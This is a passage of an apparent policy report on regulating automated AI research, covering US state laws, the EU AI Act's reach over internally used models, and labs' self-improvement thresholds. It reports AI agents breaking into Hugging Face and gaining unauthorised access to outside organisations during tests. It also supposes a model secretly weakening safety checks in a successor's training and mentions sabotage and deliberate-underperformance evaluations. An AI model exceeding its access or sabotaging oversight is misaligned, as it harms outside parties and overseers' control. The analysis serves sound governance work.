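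Critics disputed both parts of this answer. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored SB 53, said the relevant documents did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It added that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. The last objection is hard to answer because the Act let OpenAI rewrite its framework at any time.

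The Act's wording might also have weakened OpenAI's defense in court. It excuses false statements that a company makes reasonably and in good faith, but not failures to follow a framework. A judge would have had to decide what the framework required, and OpenAI's sincere belief in its own reading might not have protected it.

No ruling, penalty or settlement has become public, and the Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Ball declined to take a side because he was advising an organisation that was writing a report on SB 53. He thought the real lesson was the disorder of the argument, because no trusted institution existed to settle what an ambiguous framework required.

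The parties also never argued about self-improvement. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) rates the model below High on "AI self-improvement", so by the company's own judgement any safeguards tied to that level did not apply. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports a second allegation by the Midas Project, made in September, that OpenAI had released its Astra models without publishing promised risk assessments, including one on loss of control.

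California eventually sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The state opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena at the end of September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). It filed the lawsuit in mid-November, and the California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses OpenAI of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The complaint calls the company a public nuisance, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026). Public nuisance is an old doctrine about conduct that harms a whole community, and a state can use it without any AI statute. If the suit succeeds, California will have used general law to hold a lab liable for its internal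 testing in a case that SB 53's incident rules did not cover.

### How the audits disappeared, and where they came back

A routine audit might have settled the Codex dispute before the release. California had considered audits more than once. In 2024 the legislature passed SB 1047, which would have created a state board to oversee frontier models and set auditing standards. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and convened an expert group, and SB 53 then sought to implement the group's report. A draft of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement, along with much else, to address opponents' concerns.

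Early public drafts of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act also required audits, according to Ball. He thought removing them from both bills was probably for the better, since the drafts left open who would do the audits, what qualifications the auditors would need and how they would stay financially independent of the labs.

The New York bill of June 2025 also included something closer to a safety standard, which would have barred a developer from releasing a model that it judged to pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to MultiState's *New York’s AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on the condition that the legislature would amend it. She objected that the original imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", in a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency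 and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendment, which she signed on March 27, 2026, repealed the original text and replaced it with one based largely on California's. The section headings in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* cover transparency, reporting, disclosure and rulemaking, but not audits, whistleblowers or a ban on release.

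The amended Act still differs from SB 53. Labs must report an incident within 72 hours instead of 15 days. They must also file disclosure statements and pay towards the cost of administration, and repeat violations can cost up to $3 million each, according to BillTrack50's summary. An office within the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the Act, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California*. The department's broad power to write rules may be the most important difference. A narrower power, which would have let California's Attorney General adjust which developers the law covers, was removed from SB 53 before it passed. New York could therefore add detail without a new statute, although nobody yet knows how far its rules will go.

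Illinois brought back audits in its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026. The Act copies most of SB 53 but also requires a large developer to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. California and New York have no equivalent requirement, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The auditor must report whether the lab has substantially complied with the law, explain each deviation and assess the lab's internal controls (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The lab then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy of the report.

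The version of the bill in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* resolves some of Ball's questions. The auditor and the lab cannot have a financial interest in each other, the fee cannot depend on the result, and the auditor gets unredacted versions of what the lab has published. But the audit clause doesn't name a body to license auditors or write auditing standards for AI safety. The auditor also checks the lab against the lab's own framework, so a lab that promised to read one change in a thousand would pass if it did that.

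| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act, as amended) | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit duties from January 1, 2028 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
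| Enforcement | Attorney General | Department of Financial Services and Attorney General | Attorney General |

### The federal government

When New York amended its law in March 2026, Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) described the states as acting "in the absence of federal legislation". Congress does not appear to have passed a statute on frontier model safety since then. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that evaluates frontier models, does so by agreement with the labs.

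The White House has instead tried to limit what states can do. On December 11, 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order that directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order cannot repeal a state statute by itself. Either the agencies must persuade a court that existing federal law overrides the statute, which lawyers call preemption, or Congress must pass a law that does. Hochul still signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order, and Illinois passed its law the following summer.

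The state laws also allow for a federal system. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and all three laws can let a developer meet its incident-reporting duties by following equivalent federal rules. At least in the version of the bill that set out the details, Illinois will accept a federal substitute only if it also requires independent audits.

Trump's public position shifted during autumn 2026, but not towards supporting a statute. In September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. On October 4 he announced the "Super Intelligence Force", a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner. By early November he was telling reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported. Two weeks later he told foreign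 leaders that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg.

Neither the task force's creation nor these statements impose a duty on labs. If Congress or the courts displaced the state laws and no federal law replaced them, American labs would still have their safety frameworks, but no American frontier AI law would require the labs to follow them.

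## Does the EU AI Act cover models used only inside the company that made them?

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) is a binding statute on frontier models, and a regulator has been able to enforce it since August 2026. Unlike California's SB 53, it does not mention internal use in its list of duties. It probably covers a private model that a lab uses to build a product for European customers, but the wording also supports reading the Act as excluding such a model, and no court appears to have ruled on the question.

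### When a model counts as placed on the market

The Act treats models and systems separately. A model is the trained network, and it becomes part of a system when someone adds other components, such as a user interface. Article 2(1), which sets the Act's scope, covers placing a system on the market and putting it into service. "Putting into service" expressly includes supplying a system for the company's own use in the Union. For general-purpose models, Article 2(1) covers only placing them on the market.

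A company places a model on the market when it first supplies the model for distribution or use on the EU market as part of a commercial activity, even free of charge. Few people would say that a company does this by letting its own engineers use a model. Matteo Pistillo's legal commentary, *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, shows that a wider meaning is possible, since an EU law on deforestation treats use in a trader's own business as commercial activity. But Pistillo doubts that this fits the natural meaning of the words, and the wider meaning would erase most of the difference between the two triggers.

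The better argument for coverage comes from Recital 97. Recitals are numbered explanations printed before the articles, which help courts interpret the articles but cannot override them. This one contains four statements that bear on private models:

- A model counts as placed on the market once its maker builds it into its own system and puts that system into service.
- The duties on models do "in any case not apply" to purely internal uses, as long as these are not essential to a product or service for third parties and do not affect people's rights.
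- Models with systemic risk, roughly the most capable ones, should "always" be subject to the relevant duties.
- The definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models that a company uses solely for research, development and prototyping before placing them on the market.

This recital can be read two ways when a model used only inside a company is among the most capable in the world. A lab could cite "in any case not" to argue that the Act's obligations don't apply to the model, while the European Commission could cite "always" to argue that they do.

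The European Commission's guidance leans towards coverage. The law firm Freshfields notes that the Commission's list of ways to place a model on the market includes some internal uses. The Commission's *General FAQ* describes these as uses that are essential for providing a product or service to third parties, or that affect the rights of people in the Union. "Essential" is vague, and a lab could argue that its engineers would have managed without the model, only more slowly. That argument gets weaker as AI does more of the research, and in a closed loop, model B would not exist without model A.

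### The exemptions for research and testing

Article 2(6) exempts models and systems that a company "specifically developed and put into service" solely for scientific research. A general-purpose model will rarely qualify, because staff also use it for other work or the company later sells it. If a lab trained a model only for AI research, the exemption would depend on whether that research is "scientific". Pistillo infers from another recital that research aimed at a product does not count, but the Act defines neither scientific research nor product-oriented research.

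Pistillo therefore borrows a distinction from REACH, the EU's regulation on chemicals. Under REACH, scientific research takes place in controlled conditions and involves less than a tonne of a substance a year, while product research includes improving a production process. By analogy, studying a model that researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave would be scientific research. Getting more out of the chips that train commercial models would be product research, and A does this when it speeds up B's training program.

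The analogy is useful but far from decisive. Pistillo notes that the Large Hadron Collider is enormous and has no product. EU data protection law also describes scientific research broadly enough to include privately funded technological development. A new training method may begin as science and later be used to train next year's model.

Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on a model or system before its maker places it on the market or puts it into service. It covers work that people do on a model, not work the model does itself. The exemption applies while staff are still testing model A. Once they rely on A to write code, A is in service and the exemption has ended, at least on Pistillo's reading. But A's coding is also development work on model B, which the lab has not released, so the lab could claim the exemption again for B. Article 2(8) does not settle whether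 the exemption applies when one activity is both the use of one model and the development of another.

### When the duties on the most capable models begin

The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model reaches the threshold or the provider expects that it will. The notice helps the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, anticipate new models coming to market. In a statement on the final rules, the accompanying code's drafters assumed that about 5 to 15 companies would be affected.

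Article 55 requires these companies to evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio et al., 2025) turns these duties into detailed commitments. A company can sign the Code or show in another way that it complies with the Act.

The duties cover much of a model's development. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model's life cycle begins when its large pre-training run starts. Pre-training is the long first phase of training. Signatories to the Code must assess systemic risk over the whole life cycle, and may proceed with developing, releasing or using the model only if they find the risk acceptable.

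This goes further than SB 53, which only requires a lab to describe its approach and follow it. It also partly addresses the first item on Ball's list, the absence of safety standards for frontier models, although the lab still decides what is acceptable. The start date leaves a gap for automated research, since A could spend months designing B and running small experiments before B's main training run begins.

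The Act exempts development, yet it also imposes duties during development. One way to reconcile the two is that the duties apply to models that a company eventually releases. When the company releases B, it must be able to show that it managed the risks from the start of B's training. Pistillo warns that whether the Act covers a model the company never releases is a separate question. The company might never have to account for its earlier work on such a model.

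### Does the Act concern only human misuse?

The EU AI Act addresses risks beyond human misuse of AI. Recital 110 lists misuse as one of several influences on systemic risk, along with a model's reliability, security and level of autonomy. James McDermott and another computer scientist at the University of Galway were wrong to write, in an article carried by the technology site Stuff, that the Act is "strictly concerned with risks where humans misuse AI". They were right that it does not mention recursive self-improvement explicitly, although Recital 110 does refer to risks from models "training other models".

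The European Commission has since been more explicit. Its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists loss of control among the large-scale harms that providers must address, along with cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and incidents involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also mentions AI "acting outside human control", which can happen without a human wrongdoer.

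The Code classes the ability to automate AI research as a "source" of systemic risk, meaning a property of a model that can lead to harm. A signatory must therefore consider that ability when it assesses a model. The signatory does not break the Code merely because its models speed up its research, even tenfold.

Signatories must also prepare a report on each model for the AI Office. They must describe how they have used the model, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models, and outline how they plan to develop it over the next six months, including with the help of other AI systems. SB 53 requires neither, and these may be the Code's most useful requirements for a regulator trying to follow automated research. But signatories have to prepare the report only for models that the Act covers.

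### Model A builds model B

Suppose a lab trains a model, A, with more than 10^25 operations and gives it to its engineers inside a coding tool. The engineers use A for a year to design a second model, B. The lab sells B in the EU but never sells A.

On the narrow reading, the Act does not cover A. Article 2(1) covers general-purpose models only when a company places them on the market, and the definition in Article 3(63) leaves out models used for research or development before they are placed on the market. A recital cannot add a trigger that the articles lack. The lab would have to assess B, which might well require checking the code that A wrote for B. But it would have no duty to assess A itself, for example to find out whether A might escape from the lab's computers. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) object,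 much as Kwon and Casper do, that rules triggered by public deployment miss this kind of risk.

On the broad reading, the coding tool is an AI system that the lab has put into service for its own use, so A counts as placed on the market. The exception for purely internal processes does not apply because A's work is essential to a product, and the exemption for science does not apply because that work is aimed at a product. The lab would therefore have to notify the Commission about A, assess its ability to automate research and report on how staff use it.

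Pistillo adds that the narrow reading could perversely bring a specialised model inside an internal system under the Act while leaving out the far more capable A. Pistillo concedes that one could reply that the Act regulates general-purpose models more lightly than systems anyway. In practice, covering only the coding tool would achieve little, because most duties on systems apply to listed high-risk uses such as hiring, and the duties that matter here are those on models.

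The two readings conflict over Article 3(63), and the argument is circular because each side assumes its own answer to whether A has been placed on the market. The lab can say that A is exempt because it has only been used for research before being placed on the market. The Commission can reply that A was on the market from the day it went into the coding tool, so its use there did not come before placement.

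| Stage | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| The lab trains and tests A | Outside the Act | Duties apply to A, because the lab later puts it into service |
| Engineers use A to design B | Outside the Act | A is covered |
| B's large training run | Duties apply to B, because the lab later sells it | Duties apply to A and B |
| The lab sells B in the EU | Only B is covered | A and B are covered |
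| Variant: the lab keeps B too, and uses it to build C | Neither A nor B is covered | A and B are covered |

The variant in the last row matters most for recursive self-improvement. On the narrow reading, a lab could privately develop several generations of models, each building the next, and the first model the Act covered would be the one the lab sold.

Even the broad reading requires some link to Europe. If engineers in a Paris office use A, the lab has put the coding tool into service in the Union. Article 2(1)(c) also covers systems elsewhere if someone uses their output in the Union, which could include research results that an American lab shares with European staff. A lab could avoid both links by keeping A and its results away from its European offices. The Commission would then have to argue that A's role in a product sold in Europe is a sufficient link by itself.

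The broad reading fits the Act's purpose better, and the Commission's guidance supports it, but the Act's text more plainly supports the narrow reading. Guidance does not bind judges, so the EU's Court of Justice would make the final decision.

### What the Commission can do

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, run its own evaluation of a model, and require a company to restrict the model's availability or withdraw it from the market. The maximum fine is the higher of 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover and €15 million, far above California's maximum.

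The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It asked companies whose models pose systemic risk additional questions about Article 55. The office has also opened a channel for whistleblowers, which could be important for models used only inside a company, since outsiders may not know they exist.

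It is a small body for the job. Agence Europe reported, before the new powers took effect, that 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter from campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. The signatories complained that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations, and they want the EU to be able to check those declarations, including how much computing power a company uses. Such checks could also help reveal a large model that a lab had not reported.

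### The planned investigations

The first dispute over the Act's reach concerns tests that went wrong in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. The office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The office asked, among other things, whether the labs run their models in environments that the models cannot break out of.

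Uuk reports that in November the Commission asked for more information, including how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed afterwards. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or be delayed until January. As of December 6, the Commission had confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

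Some lawyers think that the Commission has no case, because the incidents happened during testing. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) quotes Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, who told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. Scannell called it a stretch to say that a company has put an agent into service when the agent escapes from a test. An unnamed Commission official agreed that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but argued that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

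Scannell's argument is strong for a model that nobody outside the company has used, but weaker for OpenAI's test, which involved two models, only one of them unreleased. Article 2(8) exempts testing only before a model reaches the market. If OpenAI had already released the other model in the EU, the exemption no longer covered that model, and the duties over its life cycle still applied.

The Commission's virus argument would do little about automated research, because it depends on an escape. If A quietly weakened the safety checks in B's training, nothing would leave the lab, and nobody outside would notice until B's release, if then. Bloomberg's sources said the cases could also treat the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research. A ruling on that basis would cover much more, because a lab can fail to assess A's risks even if A never escapes.

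## What do the labs' own safety frameworks promise about automated AI research?

California and the EU both require labs to manage their risks, but neither sets a level of AI research ability at which a lab must do more. The safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each describe a point at which AI contributes so much to building AI that the company should take extra precautions. In November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had reached its own threshold, though its framework almost certainly did not oblige it to stop.

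### The three thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now in version 3.4, gives two ways to meet the threshold. One is for the company's models to be able to replace all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic takes to mean within a factor of five. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of progress, which has three parts:

- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve twice as fast as they would without significant help from AI, and twice as fast as they ever did without it over at least three generations of models.
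- Automation could plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to extra staff or chips.
- The trend, if it continues, seems likely to bring even greater acceleration.

Because progress compounds, doubling its rate squares the yearly gain rather than doubling it. In Anthropic's example, computing power triples in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined gain of a factor of 9. A lab moving at twice the normal rate would have to make two years' progress in one, a gain of 9 × 9, or 81.

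The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels for "AI self-improvement". A model reaches "High" if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. "Critical" means fully automated AI research. Evidence for it could be a superhuman research-scientist agent, or a generation of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months.

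The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also has two levels. Its acceleration level applies when using a model has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past. Its automation level applies when a model can do all the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
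| Version | 3.4, July 2026 | 2, April 2025 | 3, September 2025 |
| Threshold | AI could replace all research staff, or progress doubles with AI as a plausible major cause | High: a mid-career engineer's help for every researcher. Critical: fully automated research | Acceleration: progress substantially above past rates. Automation: AI can replace any AI research team |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group | Internal governance body, using early-warning tests |
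| Safeguards | Logs of all critical development work, alignment assessments, risk reports | High: security controls. Critical: safeguards during development, not yet specified | A written safety case before release or large-scale internal use |
| Security | RAND level 4, recommended for the whole industry but not promised | High: OpenAI's own standard. Critical: not yet specified | RAND level 3 for acceleration and 4 for automation, as recommendations |
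| Pause | Only if Anthropic is clearly ahead, or if all its close rivals have strong safeguards and it does not | At Critical, until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | No fixed duty to stop development |

RAND, an American research organisation, grades the protection of model weights from 1 to 5. Level 4 should withstand ordinary operations by the most capable state hackers.

The three companies could easily reach different conclusions about the same facts. If AI tripled a lab's pace of progress, the lab would pass Anthropic's threshold and probably Google DeepMind's acceleration level, but fall well short of the fivefold speed-up in OpenAI's definition of Critical.

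Other large American developers' frameworks differ in whether they cover automated AI research. Amazon's February 2025 framework has a threshold for AI that could replace human researchers and fully automate the development of frontier models, and Amazon promised not to release such a model without adequate safeguards. Microsoft's framework of the same month covers AI research under "advanced autonomy", and Microsoft promised to pause development if it found a risk it could not sufficiently reduce. Meta's framework, also from February 2025, covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, but not automated research. xAI's August 2025 framework covered malicious use and loss of control, but had no threshold for AI research.

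### What follows when Anthropic meets its threshold

Anthropic's most relevant plan is to have what it calls "eyes on everything" in its own AI development. It would log all critical development work and use AI to search the logs for security threats, for training data that conflicts with its published principles, and for suspicious behaviour by staff or AI systems. If one model inserted a flaw into another's training program, the logs would record the change, but detecting it would depend largely on the AI searching the logs, since no person could read them all.

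The company also plans to research new ways of protecting its models and to check Claude's behavior more systematically. It describes the goals in its safety roadmap as public targets on which it will grade itself, not as "hard commitments".

Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry are much more demanding. At this threshold, a lab should be able to argue convincingly that its models could not be used or stolen to cause a catastrophe, even by a state-backed team or by malicious employees with the highest level of access, including the chief executive. The lab should also be suspicious of its own evidence, because by then AI systems may be producing much of the analysis behind its risk assessments and may be able to manipulate it. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following these recommendations unilaterally.

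The company does make some firm procedural promises. It must publish a risk report every three to six months, and a report must cover any model it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research, even if the public never gets access to that model. If a report on a model that has crossed the research threshold leaves out information that matters to the conclusion, at least one outside reviewer must see the private version and comment publicly.

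### How Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause

Anthropic promised more in earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy. In the first version, from September 2023, it committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI. In the second version, from October 2024, Anthropic kept the promise not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards and added a threshold for AI research. It split that threshold in two in March 2025. A model would reach the lower level, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, and the higher level if it could dramatically accelerate progress.

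On February 10, 2026, Anthropic said that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower threshold, but that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and required more subjective judgement than the company liked. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do for any model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced the whole policy. It dropped the unconditional promise to pause and the entry-level threshold, which Anthropic had said it could barely rule out crossing. Part of the old requirement survived under another heading, since Anthropic's risk reports still have to assess whether its models might sabotage its work.

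Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem. If one careful lab stopped while others continued, the least careful labs would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It had also found fixed lists of safeguards for future models too rigid, and now prefers to ask whether a lab can make a strong argument that its models are safe.

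The reasoning is plausible, but it applies to every lab. OpenAI had already given itself similar flexibility in April 2025, when it said it might release a model with "critical risk" if a rival had released a similar one, as Fortune (2025) reported. When each company's restraint depends on what the others do, one careless lab can free them all from their promises.

Anthropic's current policy still contains two promises to delay development, and both depend on competitors. The first applies if Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model that crosses the research threshold and has clear evidence that nobody else is close. That condition is hard to meet, since Amodei describes the American frontier companies as rarely more than a few months apart. The second applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a convincing case for its safety. Anthropic would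 then have to match their precautions before continuing. Neither promise applies in the most worrying case, a close race in which some labs are careless.

Anthropic added in April 2026 that it remained free to pause in other circumstances and would strongly consider doing so.

### Anthropic meets the threshold

Between February and July 2026, Anthropic revised version 3 of its policy four times, and two of those revisions changed the research threshold. The original wording referred to compressing two years of progress into one, which could mean doubling either the rate of AI progress or researchers' productivity. In April, Anthropic chose the first meaning, which is much harder to satisfy because, by Cotra's estimate, a lab might need to make its researchers about ten times as productive to double its overall progress.

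The July revision dealt with a lab that needs more and more help from AI just to keep up its old pace. Suppose progress used to run at a rate of 1, but would now run at 0.4 without AI because the easy ideas have gone. If AI keeps the rate at 1, progress is two and a half times as fast as it would be without AI. Anthropic decided that this would not meet its threshold, because the trend might stay flat. It explained that the threshold is meant to detect the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement.

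This is a reasonable definition of an explosion, but a poor measure of how much a lab depends on AI. A company could hand nearly all its research to AI systems without meeting the threshold's acceleration criterion, as long as the overall pace of research stayed constant. It would then cross the threshold only if its models could replace the entire research staff.

The revision took effect on July 8, a week before the cut-off date for Anthropic's August risk report, which judged the company to be below the threshold. METR was less sure, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards agreeing. The tests were little help by then. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the models scored so near the top of the best tests based on research tasks that the scores could no longer separate a strong model from a stronger one.

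Anthropic changed its decision in the autumn and disclosed the change in the prospectus for its public share sale. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of that prospectus. On October 26, the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On November 2, it added that this had occurred in the past. On November 10, it stated that it had met the threshold, based on its general pace and the models it expected to build, not on what its current models had shown. Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's news or policy pages.

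A day before the last filing, Anthropic published a safety report judging that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though Anthropic was uncertain. This is compatible with the filing, which is about a trend rather than a single model. Relying on forecasts lets a lab act earlier, since benchmark scores reveal an acceleration only after the research behind it is finished. But outsiders cannot check Anthropic's forecasts, because it has not said which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when.

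Whether a model or a trend crosses the threshold also affects what Anthropic has to do. Its promises about outside review and delaying development refer to "highly capable" models, meaning models the company concludes have crossed the threshold. If the trend has crossed it but no individual model has, Anthropic could argue that some of those promises do not yet apply.

### The delays Anthropic chose

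Anthropic did slow down in some ways. In an essay on November 30, Amodei disclosed that the company had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure its model weights and improve its alignment work. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident prompted the delay. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models. A release pause protects the public from misuse of a model, but it need not slow automated research, because the lab's staff can keep using the model to build the next one.

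A third measure directly targets this loop. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use that model for research meant to make future models more capable. It can presumably still use the model for safety research. Anthropic calls the rule an experiment and a first small step.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) thinks the 14-day wait is so short that it is nearly worthless. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from its most dangerous stage, so the waits would total 12 weeks. The real slowdown would probably be shorter, since the previous model can continue the research during each wait. But a fixed wait matters more as development gets faster. Two weeks is about an eighth of a four-month cycle but nearly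 half of a one-month cycle.

Anthropic chose all three measures outside its written framework. Version 3.4 was still current when Anthropic updated its policy page on December 2, so the 14-day rule lacks even the limited protection of the policy's procedure for changes. That may soon change. *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the company promised a policy framework on the pace of AI development by that date in a roadmap dated October 19.

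Amodei considers a complete halt neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

On paper, OpenAI has the strictest pause of the three. If a model under development reaches Critical, OpenAI must have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. It must halt further development until it has specified those safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post on the 2025 revision, noted that the company had not yet done so, and *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* makes the same point about the 2026 models. OpenAI could therefore end a halt by writing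 its own standard and deciding that the standard had been met.

OpenAI's ratings for self-improvement have attracted less attention than its ratings for hacking. In February 2026, it rated GPT-5.3-Codex below High on self-improvement. By August, its agents were working far more hours than its researchers. That sounds a lot like the High threshold of giving every researcher a "highly performant" engineer as an assistant, but the agents still often needed human help with longer tasks. Human engineers need some guidance too, so this does not settle whether OpenAI had reached High. OpenAI would need to specify in its framework how much supervision such an engineer should need.

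Cybersecurity shows how hard it can be to tell whether a model has reached OpenAI's Critical level. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that if this was not Critical, OpenAI had to explain much better how the threshold worked. The same article raised the possibility that Critical required a more severe kind of flaw, such as one giving deep control of a computer's operating system. When OpenAI assessed a model more capable than its earlier ones, it concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities. A company that cannot rule out Critical capabilities has to decide whether to act as if the model had them, and OpenAI would face the same choice with self-improvement.

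In October, Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up, which implies that it had not reached its acceleration level, at least by its own index. It defines that level by comparing progress with past rates, much as Anthropic now does, so AI that only prevents a slowdown would not count.

### When a promise becomes binding

California's SB 53 can turn a lab's published promises into legal duties, but the lab chooses which document to publish for that purpose. Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and says it addresses SB 53's requirements in separate compliance frameworks. OpenAI also has a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which has risk tiers for cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, but no separate tier for self-improvement.

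A lab might therefore be able to put its most specific promises about automated research in a document that the Act does not enforce. Ball assumed in early 2026 that SB 53 bound OpenAI to its Preparedness Framework, and a court might agree, but a lab with two frameworks could argue otherwise. It would still have to avoid false or misleading statements about its risks. Its statements to investors must not be false or misleading either, which may be why Anthropic's decision about its threshold appeared first in a prospectus.

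Even a binding framework is easy to change. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to represent the company's public mission. Anthropic must publish the new text by the day it takes effect and log the differences. It does not have to give advance notice, and no one outside the company can veto the change.

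In its first year under the policy, Anthropic finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. It disclosed this, said the delay had improved the results, and extended the interval to six months. The new interval may well be better, but Anthropic didn't need approval from any outside body to change it.

### Labs as judges of their own thresholds

The main criticism of these frameworks is that the same company defines the danger, runs the test and judges the result, while its revenue depends on the outcome. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* cites the GPT-5.5 safety report, in which outside evaluators took part in the tests for biology, hacking and deliberate underperformance, but not in those for self-improvement. The post also questions what would count as a "superhuman research-scientist", given that models already outperform people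 at some research tasks, and calls for independent bodies to decide when a model has crossed a threshold.

Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, compares six arrangements for governing AI and rates voluntary lab commitments as the weakest in design, though the ratings are one person's judgement. Rost uses a standard account of accountability with three conditions: outsiders can see what an organisation does, a competent body can demand an explanation, and that body can impose consequences. The labs' frameworks partly meet the first condition through published reports. Anthropic's outside reviewers come close to meeting the second, but they cannot order the company to stop.

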